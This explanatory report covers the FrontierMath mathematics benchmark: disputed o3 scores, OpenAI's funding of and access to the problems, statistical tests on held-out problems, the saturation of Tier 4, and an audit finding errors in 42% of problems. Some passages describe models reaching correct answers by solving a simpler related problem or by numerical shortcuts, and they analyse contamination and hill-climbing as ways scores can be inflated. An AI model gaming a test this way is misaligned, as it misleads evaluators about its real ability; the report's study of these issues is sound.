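Epoch AI ran its tests on the 290 private problems of the February 2025 version, which had a larger share of Tier 3 problems. This must have lowered the scores somewhat, and the maximum effect can be calculated.

If a model's success rate within each tier was the same on both versions, the new mix of tiers lowers its score most when it solves nothing in Tier 3. Its old score would then be 1.25 times its new one, because the weights of Tiers 1 and 2 both fell by a fifth. So o3-mini's 11% would have been at most about 14% on the old mix, and o3's 10% at most 12.5%.

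The problems added within each tier may also have been harder than the old ones. But 11% of 290 is about 32 solved problems. Even if all of them were among the original 180, the score on those would have been 18%, and adding all ten public problems would bring it to 23%. The same extreme assumptions give about 22% for o3. Both figures are below what OpenAI reported, so the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap and probably explains only a small part of it.

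### Answers that never arrive

Server failures can also affect a score, since models run on their developers' servers. When Epoch AI tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon after its release, 10 of the 290 problems still had no answer after at least ten retries each, and Epoch AI counted them as wrong. At the model's usual success rate of 38%, this lowered its score by a little over one percentage point. In an early test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored only 10%, 21 problems (7% of the set) went unanswered for the same reason. Errors were so frequent with DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, that Epoch AI tested it on only a random sample of 100 problems, which left the score with a wider margin of error.

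Ignoring the missing answers can be much more misleading. On its high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of ARC Prize's 100 hidden puzzles, and 82% of those were right. Counting the other 63 as wrong would have lowered the score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard after noticing that o3 had finished the easier puzzles first.

### What users could get

The score of about 10% was the better guide for anyone deciding whether to pay for o3 in April 2025, because the 25.2% came from an earlier model with a larger compute budget, and customers could get neither. The higher score was more useful for predicting what AI would soon be able to do, since it showed that an existing system could already solve a quarter of the problems with enough compute. OpenAI presented the 25.2% with only three words about the settings, which was either a mistake or salesmanship.

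The gap also fed a suspicion that o3 had been trained on the problems, because OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark and had access to most of it. The gap alone is poor evidence of this. A model can produce a memorised answer with little compute, so contamination would tend to raise the low-compute score as well as the high one, and would also show up in Epoch AI's tests of the same model. The low scores of o3-mini under Epoch AI's conditions are mild evidence against contamination. They don't settle the matter for the o3 of December 2024, because Epoch AI never tested that model and a partly memorised solution might appear in only one attempt out of many.

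Public models reached o3's December 2024 score within a year. According to Scientific American, Glazer had found by April 2025 that o4-mini could solve around 20% of the problems. In September GPT-5 was one correct answer short of 25%, and by 17 October Epoch AI had measured GPT-5 scores of 27% and 29%.

Publicly available models first passed 25% in Epoch AI's own tests about ten months after OpenAI's announcement. For these models, Besiroglu's original forecast was only two or three months too late.

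## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath and its access to the problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns its core problems and has the solutions to most of them. Few people knew this when the company announced o3's score in December 2024. When this became widely known a month later, many people suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems.

### How OpenAI's role became public

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former head of GitHub, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI approached several potential funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems.

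The mathematicians who wrote the problems signed non-disclosure agreements. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. Under its contract with Epoch AI, OpenAI was to get the problems and most of the solutions.

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before announcing FrontierMath on 8 November 2024 and got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. That day, Epoch AI added a sentence to its research paper, quoted by The Decoder: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this what kind of support OpenAI had given, who owned the problems or who had the answers.

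In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that FrontierMath's contributors had been working for OpenAI without knowing it. According to the post, most of them had thought that only Epoch AI would use their problems. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI had "a large fraction" of the problems and solutions. Within about a week, Epoch AI disclosed in a fuller statement that OpenAI owned all 300 problems.

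### Who owns the problems and who can see them

According to the conflict-of-interest statement now attached to the announcement by Besiroglu and colleagues, OpenAI "fully owns" the 300 problems in the base set. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch AI also keeps a holdout set, meaning problems whose solutions, or whose statements and solutions, OpenAI does not have. In March 2026, Epoch AI described OpenAI's access to the private problems of v1 as follows:

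| Private problems (v1) | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 237 in Tiers 1–3 | Yes | Yes |
| 53 in Tiers 1–3 | Yes | No |
| 28 in Tier 4 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 in Tier 4 | No | No |

The original plan for the base set was to withhold 50 randomly chosen solutions. Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later, has a stricter holdout.

OpenAI still has "exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark" in v2, according to Epoch AI, which doesn't give exact numbers. The numbers must have changed, because v2 has fewer problems.

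Other companies receive problem statements when Epoch AI tests their models on their own servers, which creates a risk that they could collect the problems. Epoch AI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's machines "for data security". The same risk applies to OpenAI and the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, since Epoch AI has repeatedly tested OpenAI's models on them. There is no evidence that any company has collected problems this way.

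### What the contributors were not told

Mathematicians might help a nonprofit build a secret test, perhaps for a modest fee, but refuse to do the same work for OpenAI. Critics thought this was especially likely of contributors who worried about the dangers of AI. They might have seen a hard test as an early warning, but would not have wanted to give a leading developer a tool for building stronger models.

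Epoch AI accepted the complaint, but its explanations do not quite agree on what its contract allowed it to disclose. Besiroglu wrote in January that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and about OpenAI's access to the data. He said Epoch AI had told some mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but not systematically and without naming the lab. In a fuller statement days later, Epoch AI said the contract "did not prevent us from disclosing to our contributors" that an AI company was the sponsor.

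Both can be true if the contract only stopped Epoch AI from naming OpenAI. In that case, though, the contract does not explain why many contributors never heard that any AI company was involved.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, gave a third account in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He called it a mistake to have disclosed "the OpenAI funding relationship" only to contributors who explicitly asked. Taken literally, this means some contributors learned that the funder was OpenAI, which contradicts Besiroglu's account. Sevilla may just have worded it less carefully.

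The contract is an even weaker excuse for Epoch AI's silence after 20 December, because by then it could name OpenAI in public. Epoch AI has acknowledged that it still did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Besiroglu conceded that openness with the contributors should have been a condition of the deal from the start.

Epoch AI then contacted contributors individually and promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part. It also promised not to release another benchmark without naming the funders. In its reports on OpenAI's later Tier 4 records, it states which problems OpenAI has.

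### Training on the problems

If OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems and their solutions, the model could have recalled answers it was unable to work out. Besiroglu said there was "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". Several people urged him to get it in writing. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but nobody outside OpenAI could have checked the training data either way.

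OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all", which would rule out subtler uses as well as training. OpenAI itself had not answered a question about training when Meyer (2025) reported on the dispute for Fortune on 21 January, in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told the magazine that OpenAI should disclose whether it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". He also asked about data augmentation, the practice of making new training examples by varying existing ones. Augmentation would be harder to detect than plain copying, because searching the training data for the original problems would find nothing.

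Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI believed that the o3 score was "legit" and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model itself on a holdout set. It was still "currently developing" that set, so it had no finished one to check the result with when OpenAI tested o3 in December. Besiroglu had written of the holdout set as if it already existed.

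The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought Glazer was naive about incentives. A scientist caught lying about a result loses their career, he argued, but a firm that may come to dominate a market only has to hide a lie until its lead is unbeatable, because by then customers have nowhere else to go. This is a reason not to rely on OpenAI's reputation, but it is not evidence that anyone cheated. Besiroglu pointed out that OpenAI also had a reason to keep the test clean, since a developer needs uncontaminated problems to find out how good its own models are.

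Romer's more specific objection to the planned holdout set was that OpenAI would still see the problem statements, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or pay the problems' writers for their solutions. He is right that this holdout offers little protection against fraud. It is more useful against carelessness, such as a file of solutions ending up in the training data, because OpenAI has no such file for the held-out problems. In Tier 4, where Epoch AI withholds the statements too, OpenAI would first have to obtain the problems.

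Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. Epoch AI published a score for the public version of o3 in April 2025, and the result was unflattering to OpenAI, its funder. But Epoch AI never tested the December version, which Romer was writing about, so his prediction held for that model.

Several AI models seem to have worked out the answer to one of the public problems rather than repeating its published solution. The problem contained a misprint, and Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the models had been giving 281,718,171,540, the correct answer to the problem as misprinted. A model repeating the published answer would have given the answer to the intended problem. This evidence comes from only one problem, and Epoch AI did not say which models they were.

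### Hill-climbing on the score

OpenAI could also have benefited without training on the problems. A developer tries many versions of a model before releasing one. It could test each version on FrontierMath and keep the changes that raise the score, a practice called hill-climbing. This requires a copy of the problems and answers, because a developer can't wait for Epoch AI to mark every experiment.

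Hill-climbing can inflate a score through luck. Suppose a company compares ten versions of a model, each of which would score 25% on an unlimited supply of similar problems. On a set of 237, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 237) ≈ 2.8 percentage points.

The best score among ten versions will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level, or 29%. The best among a hundred will be about 2.5 standard deviations above it, or 32%. The gain would be smaller in practice, because real versions of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Luck of this kind could add several points to a score, but it could not raise a score from 2% to 25%.

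Hill-climbing can also lead to real improvement, since a training method that raises the score on these problems may well make the model better at mathematics in general. Users would welcome that, but some contributors would not have wanted to help with it. Their complaint is stronger the more the higher scores reflect real improvement.

McAleese's denial also covers this use, and it is easier to believe because OpenAI announced o3 only six weeks after the benchmark's release. But the denial applies only to o1 and o3. In March 2025, in the discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Olli Järviniemi thought it likely that OpenAI was hill-climbing on the benchmark "at least indirectly".

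McAleese also said that hard, uncontaminated benchmarks are "incredibly valuable". Critics asked what a developer would use one for, other than deciding what to build next. A company could use it just to measure or advertise finished models. But a team that sees its experiments' scores will find it hard to ignore them when choosing among the experiments, and the agreement Besiroglu described covered only training.

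### Unequal access among AI companies

Romer compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam questions in advance and hires help to prepare, while everyone else first sees them on exam day. Google, Anthropic and xAI can't run the private problems whenever they like, so they can't use them to compare experiments.

Epoch AI largely conceded the point. Sevilla wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI being the only company with access had "diminished confidence" in the results for its models. He promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of its future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by selling access to any company.

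Epoch AI has applied this to its collection of unsolved problems. Companies can pay to use the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and Epoch AI has committed to grant access "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". The fee still favours rich companies, but Epoch AI has no secret answer key to hand over, because nobody knew the answers when it posed the problems.

The promise came too late for FrontierMath itself. Järviniemi pointed out that publishing problems once all the leading models can solve them would let the public see what the models can do, but that OpenAI's exclusive rights presumably prevent Epoch AI from doing so.

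Epoch AI has also accepted money from xAI, which paid for the test of its Grok 4 model in July 2025 and provided computing credits. Epoch AI did not sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it published a Tier 4 score of 2%, which server errors on eight of the 48 problems had probably lowered a little. xAI's payment therefore did not secure a good result, but paying for a single test gives a company much less influence than owning the problems.

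### Results on the held-out problems

If OpenAI's access helps its models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI has published this comparison for three models. The numbers of problems for GPT-5.4 Pro follow from its percentages:

| Model | Set | Solved, OpenAI has solutions | Solved, held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.17 |
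| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this unusual if the model were equally likely to solve problems in both groups. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

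On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved half of all the problems. The standard test divides the gap between the two groups by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (0.519 − 0.415) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 0.104 / 0.076 ≈ 1.37.

A value at least this far from zero, in either direction, would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The 95% range for the true gap runs from scores about 4 points higher on the held-out problems to scores about 25 points higher on the others. The result is therefore compatible with either no benefit from access or a large one.

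The held-out problems were probably also harder. OpenAI must already have had the answers to the 180 problems it tested o3 on, so the withheld solutions should belong to the 120 problems that Epoch AI added later. About 75 of those 120 were in Tier 3, compared with about 45 of the original 180.

A hypothetical model that gets no help from OpenAI's access to the problems solves 70% of Tier 1, 60% of Tier 2 and 30% of Tier 3, or 50% overall. If the held-out problems are a random sample of the 120 newer ones, this model would score between 42% and 43% on them and 52% on the rest, which is almost exactly GPT-5.4 Pro's result. These success rates are only illustrative, and with 60%, 50% and 45% the gap would shrink to about two points. Still, the difference in difficulty between the held-out problems and the rest could explain most of the ten-point gap.

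On Tier 4 the gap goes the other way. The numbers are small enough that it is better to count the possibilities directly, with Fisher's exact test. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If those 18 were spread at random, the chance that exactly k of them would be among the 20 held-out problems is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(28, 18 − k) / C(48, 18),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For k = 11, the actual result, this gives 2.7%. The chance of 11 or more is 3.5%. The test also counts results in the other direction that are no more likely than the actual one, which here means 4 or fewer, and these add 3.3%. The total is 6.8%, just short of significance.

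GPT-5.2 Pro's gap was larger, and the same test gives a p-value of 0.03. Epoch AI described this as "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that the model did unusually well on the problems OpenAI has. That is correct, but the result also suggests that the held-out Tier 4 problems are easier for these models. If so, OpenAI's access could have helped somewhat with the other 28 problems without the effect showing in this comparison. The three Tier 4 results are also not independent, because the models come from the same company and faced largely the same problems.

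Comparing other companies' models would help to show whether difficulty or OpenAI's access explains the gaps between the two groups. If a Google model showed the same gaps, the problems themselves would have to be the cause. If its gaps differed, OpenAI's access would be a more likely explanation. Epoch AI's reports on these three models give the split only for OpenAI's.

The held-out scores show that OpenAI's later models did not merely recite answers. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of 20 exceptionally hard problems whose statements and solutions OpenAI did not have, and Epoch AI had already found that five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved were held out. If GPT-5.4 Pro had memorised all 237 solutions in the base set, it would have scored close to 100% on that set instead of 52%.

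They do not rule out a smaller benefit. If access caused the whole ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3, it gave GPT-5.4 Pro about 25 extra correct answers. Without them, its score would have dropped from 50% to about 42%, which is roughly level with the best score at the end of 2025. The comparison also can't detect hill-climbing that made a model better at mathematics in general, since that model would improve on the held-out problems too.

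GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score leaves hardly any room for a gap between the held-out problems and those OpenAI can access. OpenAI reported 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems in v2. The removal of seven problems in June 2026 left at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems. If Epoch AI still withholds those 13, the model solved at least 12 of them.

### Scores of companies without access

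Companies that do not have the problems have often come close to OpenAI's scores. In October 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved one fewer Tier 4 problem than GPT-5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro later reached a Tier 4 score that no model beat until GPT-5.2 Pro.

On the v2 version of Tier 4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 73.2%, according to OpenAI figures reproduced by the software company Vellum. So a developer could reach very high scores without having the problems. These results don't rule out that having the problems helped OpenAI, because the companies' models also differ in many other ways.

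The pooled runs of October 2025 are weaker evidence on this point than they appear, because three of Epoch AI's six groups of runs consisted entirely of OpenAI models. Most of the problems that any model had solved were solved in at least two groups, but that could happen without any other company's model having solved them. Deep Think's result is more useful. In its only run, it solved two problems that none of the other 126 runs had solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in 32 runs.

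### The o3 score

None of these comparisons includes the o3 of December 2024, which only OpenAI tested, on problems whose answers it had.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored well above 25% on the held-out problems. This makes it more believable that an expensive early system could have reached 25% legitimately, but it cannot show how many of o3's 45 or so correct answers, if any, depended on OpenAI's access. Outsiders would need the December model or OpenAI's records of how it trained and tested that model to find out.

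## Tier 4 and its fall in fourteen months

Epoch AI added a fourth tier because models were already solving too much of the base set. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* reports that Elliot Glazer moved on to the new tier after finding in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. The work probably began earlier, soon after o3 scored 25%. *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* (Asok, 2025) reports that mathematicians at a conference in Seattle that January were already discussing Epoch AI's requests for problems.

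Tier 4 came out on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems, two of them public. The best model at the time solved three of the other 48. On 12 September 2026, fourteen months later, QbitAI reported that AI had solved every problem left in the set at least once.

### Short research projects with an answer at the end

Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the problems. QbitAI describes each one as a few weeks' research in the author's own field, compressed into a question that a computer could mark. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, told Research in Poland (2025) that the answer had to be a very large number so that a model could not guess it. He said his problem drew on everything he had learned in his career as a mathematician.

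Such authors were hard to recruit. At first Epoch AI wrote to mathematicians and offered them money. Asok reports that many had never heard of Epoch AI and did not believe the offer, and that others were not interested in the money. The reward was $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

Paying only for problems that o4-mini failed made a low launch score for that model almost certain, however hard the problems were for AI in general. It didn't guarantee a score of zero, because a model may fail a problem once and solve it the next time. Suppose o4-mini had a 10% chance of solving a certain problem on each attempt. If an author tried it three times, it would fail all three with a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, and the problem would qualify. Some of the three problems that o4-mini solved at launch may have qualified this way.

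The filter only partly explains the low scores. Wolf reported that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 all scored 0%, even though nobody had picked the problems to defeat them. These models were weaker at mathematics than o4-mini.

### The weekend in Berkeley

To finish the set faster, Epoch AI invited mathematicians to a two-day meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. Scientific American put the number at 30. In *What should we do as mathematicians with AI?* (2025), Seewoo Lee, a graduate student who attended, recalled 30 to 40 people, including perhaps one other graduate student. Epoch AI covered travel and lodging and paid each participant $1,500. On the meeting's website, Epoch AI said it wanted the finished set to measure AI's progress "towards autonomous research capability".

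The participants worked in groups by field: number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, topology and geometry, and combinatorics. As in the base set, each problem needed a definite answer that nobody could guess. If a problem required heavy computation, its author also had to supply a program that found the answer in less than an hour on ordinary hardware. In Epoch AI's standard tests, a model's code may run for only 30 seconds at a time, so a model that found the author's method might still have to split the calculation into pieces or think of a faster method.

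Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* lists five judges, including Ken Ono for number theory, Igor Pak for combinatorics and Ravi Vakil for algebraic geometry. They were to give a prize for the best problem, based on its originality, its depth and how long they expected AI to be unable to solve it.

Ono, a professor at the University of Virginia who also consulted for Epoch AI, told the press that on the Saturday night he gave o4-mini a problem that experts would recognise as an open question in number theory, suitable for a doctoral student. He watched the model work for about ten minutes. It spent two minutes on the literature, then tried a simplified "toy" version of the question, then the real one. Its answer ended with a statement that no citation was necessary because the model had computed the "mystery number" itself.

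Early the next morning Ono warned the other participants over Signal. He told Scientific American, "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening." He also said colleagues had described such models as "approaching mathematical genius".

The anecdote is about one problem, and the article calls the solution correct without reporting how anyone checked it. Checking matters more than usual here because a truly open question has no known answer to compare against. By the end of the weekend, the group had also found ten questions that o4-mini could not answer. Live Science reprinted the article under the headline *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, which gives no hint of those ten questions.

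### Objections to the coverage

Aravind Asok, who wrote with input from five other mathematicians, including Vakil, one of the judges, thought the press had exaggerated. He pointed out that the meeting was not especially secret, since Epoch AI had advertised it on social media and the non-disclosure agreement covered only the problems. He responded to claims that the models were faster than professional mathematicians by noting that calculators are also faster at adding.

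Asok objected mainly to what counted as a solution. When a model gave the correct answer, its reasoning trace sometimes showed that it had solved a much simpler related problem with the same answer. Asok wrote that he would fail a student for this in an exam. He also noticed that stories about solved problems spread from group to group and created an echo. Ono's message to everyone on Signal could easily have had that effect, whatever the quality of the solution it described.

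The models' abilities varied a good deal by field:

- In combinatorics, they applied standard methods well, such as solving linear recurrences. They got stuck on problems that took several steps and some ingenuity, even when participants gave them the relevant papers or the correct first steps.
- In algebraic geometry, they could respond differently to the same problem depending on whether it was phrased in terms of shapes or in terms of the corresponding algebra. People who work in the field switch between the two with relative ease.
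- In topology and geometry, participants saw no aptitude for geometric reasoning. The models could not draw a simple diagram of a knot and manipulate it, for example.

Asok did find the models impressive in areas with plenty of literature, where they could pick out suitable lemmas and build on them. Ono was a number theorist reporting one remarkable result, so his account does not really conflict with Asok's. Scientific American's article also included criticism. Yang-Hui He compared o4-mini to a very good graduate student, but he also accused it of "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything so confidently that people might believe it.

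According to Asok, most participants did not think they were writing research problems. In research, one often does not know whether a problem has a solution, and learning that it does can make a great difference. Every Tier 4 problem was known to have one. Before the high scores arrived, many participants said openly that they would not credit a model with understanding even if it solved their problem, so this view was not a reaction to the scores.

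### What people expected of Tier 4

The organisers asked for problems that would be difficult even for future models, which made the participants nervous. If o4-mini already seemed close to a solution in its reasoning trace, they assumed a later model would solve the problem.

Pak, the judge for combinatorics, gave the longest range. He said that some problems "will be solved within 5, 10 years" but that AI might not manage others for the next 50. Wolf quoted him five days after the launch and named Epoch AI as the source. Taken literally, "within" ten years is an upper limit, and it held easily. Pak mentioned 50 years only as a possibility, but he presumably did not expect AI to solve the whole set by the following autumn.

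According to QbitAI, Epoch AI once wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades. QbitAI added that people now repeatedly bring up the sentence to mock it.

Forecasts for the first few months were better. Traders in a small Manifold market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, thought the best score at the end of 2025 would most likely be 10–20%, and it was 19%. They didn't need to know which problems were hard, as the judges did to award their prize. Ono later said in Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?* that it is very difficult to predict which problems those are.

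### The scores, problem by problem

With so few problems, the number solved is more informative than the percentage:

| Date | Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 5 of 48 | 10% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 31% |
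| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 19 of 48 | 40% |
| 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| 12 June 2026 | *v2 replaces v1: scores above and below this line are not comparable* | | |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 41 | 83% |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | 19 of 41 | 46% |
| By September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 41 | 88% |
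| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 98% |

The scores for GPT-5.5 Pro and for Qwen3.8-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from LLM Reference, a website that collects benchmark results.

Epoch AI usually runs models automatically, with Python as the only tool, but it tested Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand in their chat apps, where the models could also search the web. It tested GPT-5 Pro both ways. The model solved six problems each time, but only four of them were the same.

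Google's co-mathematician solved 23 problems, but it is a whole research system, so its score can't be fairly compared with the 18 or 19 solved by a single model. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Claude models come from OpenAI, which reported each model's best score at any reasoning setting. Choosing the best of several results favours lucky runs, though luck can add little to scores near the top of the scale.

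Much of the sudden rise in mid-2026 came with v2, in which Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. The earlier increase is easier to interpret. In October 2025, Epoch AI counted nine problems that any model had solved in any run. Five months later, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 in a single run, so at least half of its correct answers were to problems that no model had solved by October. On the base set, the same model solved fewer problems than earlier models had solved between them, so its whole gain there could have come from solving the same problems more reliably. Greater reliability cannot explain the gain on Tier 4 since October, unless the models of that time could have solved many more of the problems with more attempts. Epoch AI had run them far fewer times on Tier 4 than it ran GPT-5 on the base set.

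The number of problems solved by at least one model rose to 17 in January and 20 in March. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 problems, but other models had already solved all but one of them. By September, at least one model had solved each of the 41 private problems in v2.

### How much one problem matters

One correct answer was worth 2.1 percentage points on v1 and is worth 2.4 on v2, so small disagreements about marking can noticeably change a score. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5's score as 90.2% and OpenAI gives it as 87.8%, a difference of one problem (37 versus 36). In January 2026 Epoch AI found that it had wrongly denied GPT-5 Pro credit for one problem. Correcting that error alone would raise the model's score from 13% to 15%.

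There is also the question of what a score says about other problems of the same kind. If the 41 problems are a random sample of such problems, the exact 95% ranges for a model's true success rate are wide:

| Model | Solved | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 87% to 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 of 41 | 74% to 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 41 | 68% to 93% |

The ranges overlap, but that is a crude way to compare models that faced the same problems. It is better to look only at the problems that one model solved and the other missed. GPT-6 Astra solved four more than Claude Fable 5. The clearest result this allows is that Astra solved four problems Fable missed, and Fable solved none that Astra missed. If the models were equally good, each of those four problems would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model with a probability of

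2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

That probability is too high to rule out chance. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by six problems, and the same calculation gives 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. But if Sol solved the one problem that Astra missed, the split is seven to one and the probability rises to 7%. So Tier 4 alone is weak evidence that Astra was better at mathematics than Fable, and only moderate evidence that it was better than Sol. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports stronger evidence that Astra was better than Fable, since Astra also set a record on an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks.

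When GPT-5 Pro beat Deep Think by one problem in October 2025, Epoch AI announced the record and said in the same sentence that the lead was not statistically significant. But the rise from three problems to 18 is too large for luck to plausibly explain.

Astra solved 40 of the 41 problems, so a better model can beat its score by only one. Tier 4 still separates weaker models, as Qwen3.8-Max's 46% shows, but it can no longer rank the best ones. Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same as Fable 5 on Tier 4, although it more than doubled the older model's score on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing. Its mathematics may not have improved, but a moderate improvement would also have been easy to miss, because Fable 5 had left only five problems unsolved.

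### The authors' verdicts and the last problem

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 solved one of Ono's Tier 4 problems. He reviewed the solution favourably overall but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour, a much calmer verdict than the one from Berkeley. Dan Romik, another number theorist, was impressed by the solution to his problem.

GPT-5.2 Pro solved two versions of a problem by Joel Hass, who works on low-dimensional topology and geometry. Eight months earlier, participants in Berkeley had seen no aptitude for geometric reasoning. GPT-5.2 Pro may have acquired some, or it may have calculated the answer without using a picture.

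No model solved Naskręcki's problem until March, when Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 on Tier 4 ten more times and it solved the problem in one of those runs. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every Tier 4 problem in a single run.

The last problem to be solved was by Jay Pantone, an associate professor at Marquette University who works on combinatorics. Models had used numerical shortcuts on two of his other problems, but he said Astra's solution to this one was quite close to his own. He also said he now found it hard to be surprised, since Astra had been solving famous open problems in the same weeks. His judgement is stronger evidence of Astra's ability than the point it earned, because the marking program would also have accepted an answer reached by a shortcut.

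According to QbitAI, the claim that AI had solved every problem combines results from all models and all runs, so it is compatible with Astra's 97.6%. In the run that OpenAI reported, Astra probably missed some other problem that AI had already solved.

Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 had been an attempt to keep four familiar features of benchmarks: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and human experts who can still do better than the machine. In May 2026, before Astra existed, Greg Burnham had argued that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of these. His later remark about the end of one era and the start of another appeared on OpenAI's own launch page, where favorable comments are expected, but it is consistent with that earlier argument.

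## Errors in 42% of the problems and what correcting them changed

When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, its makers estimated that about one problem in 20 contained an error. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI checked the whole set with the help of AI and corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems. It released the revised set as v2 on 12 June. The same models scored much higher on v2 than on the original.

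### From one in 20 to two in five

In 2024 expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Other reviewers then rechecked a random sample and found errors that needed correcting in about one problem in 20. Besiroglu and colleagues considered this comparable to the error rate of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They promised more expert review and higher bounties for reporting mistakes. By October 2025, Epoch AI was giving its original estimate of the error rate as 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems.

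On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. The human review didn't shrink the total. A third of 350 is about 117, and a month later the count stood at 147:

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 | Share with errors |
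|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Tier 4 had slightly fewer errors than Tiers 1–3, but Epoch AI removed more than a third of Tier 4's faulty problems, compared with 4% of those in Tiers 1–3. A Tier 4 problem can involve weeks of research, so repairing one may mean redoing much of that work.

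An unlucky sample in 2024 can't explain the low estimate of one faulty problem in 20. If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance of finding at most one among 20 is about 0.03%, provided the reviewers notice every fault. The problems that Epoch AI added later can't explain it either. The base set had 180 problems in November 2024, so an error rate of one in 20 would mean nine faulty ones. The other 119 faulty problems would then have to be among the 120 added by February 2025.

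The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, unless the 2026 audit counted much smaller ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", which suggests that they were easy to overlook but serious. If the early problems were as faulty as the whole set, the second reviewers caught about one error in eight.

### A misprint that stood for four months

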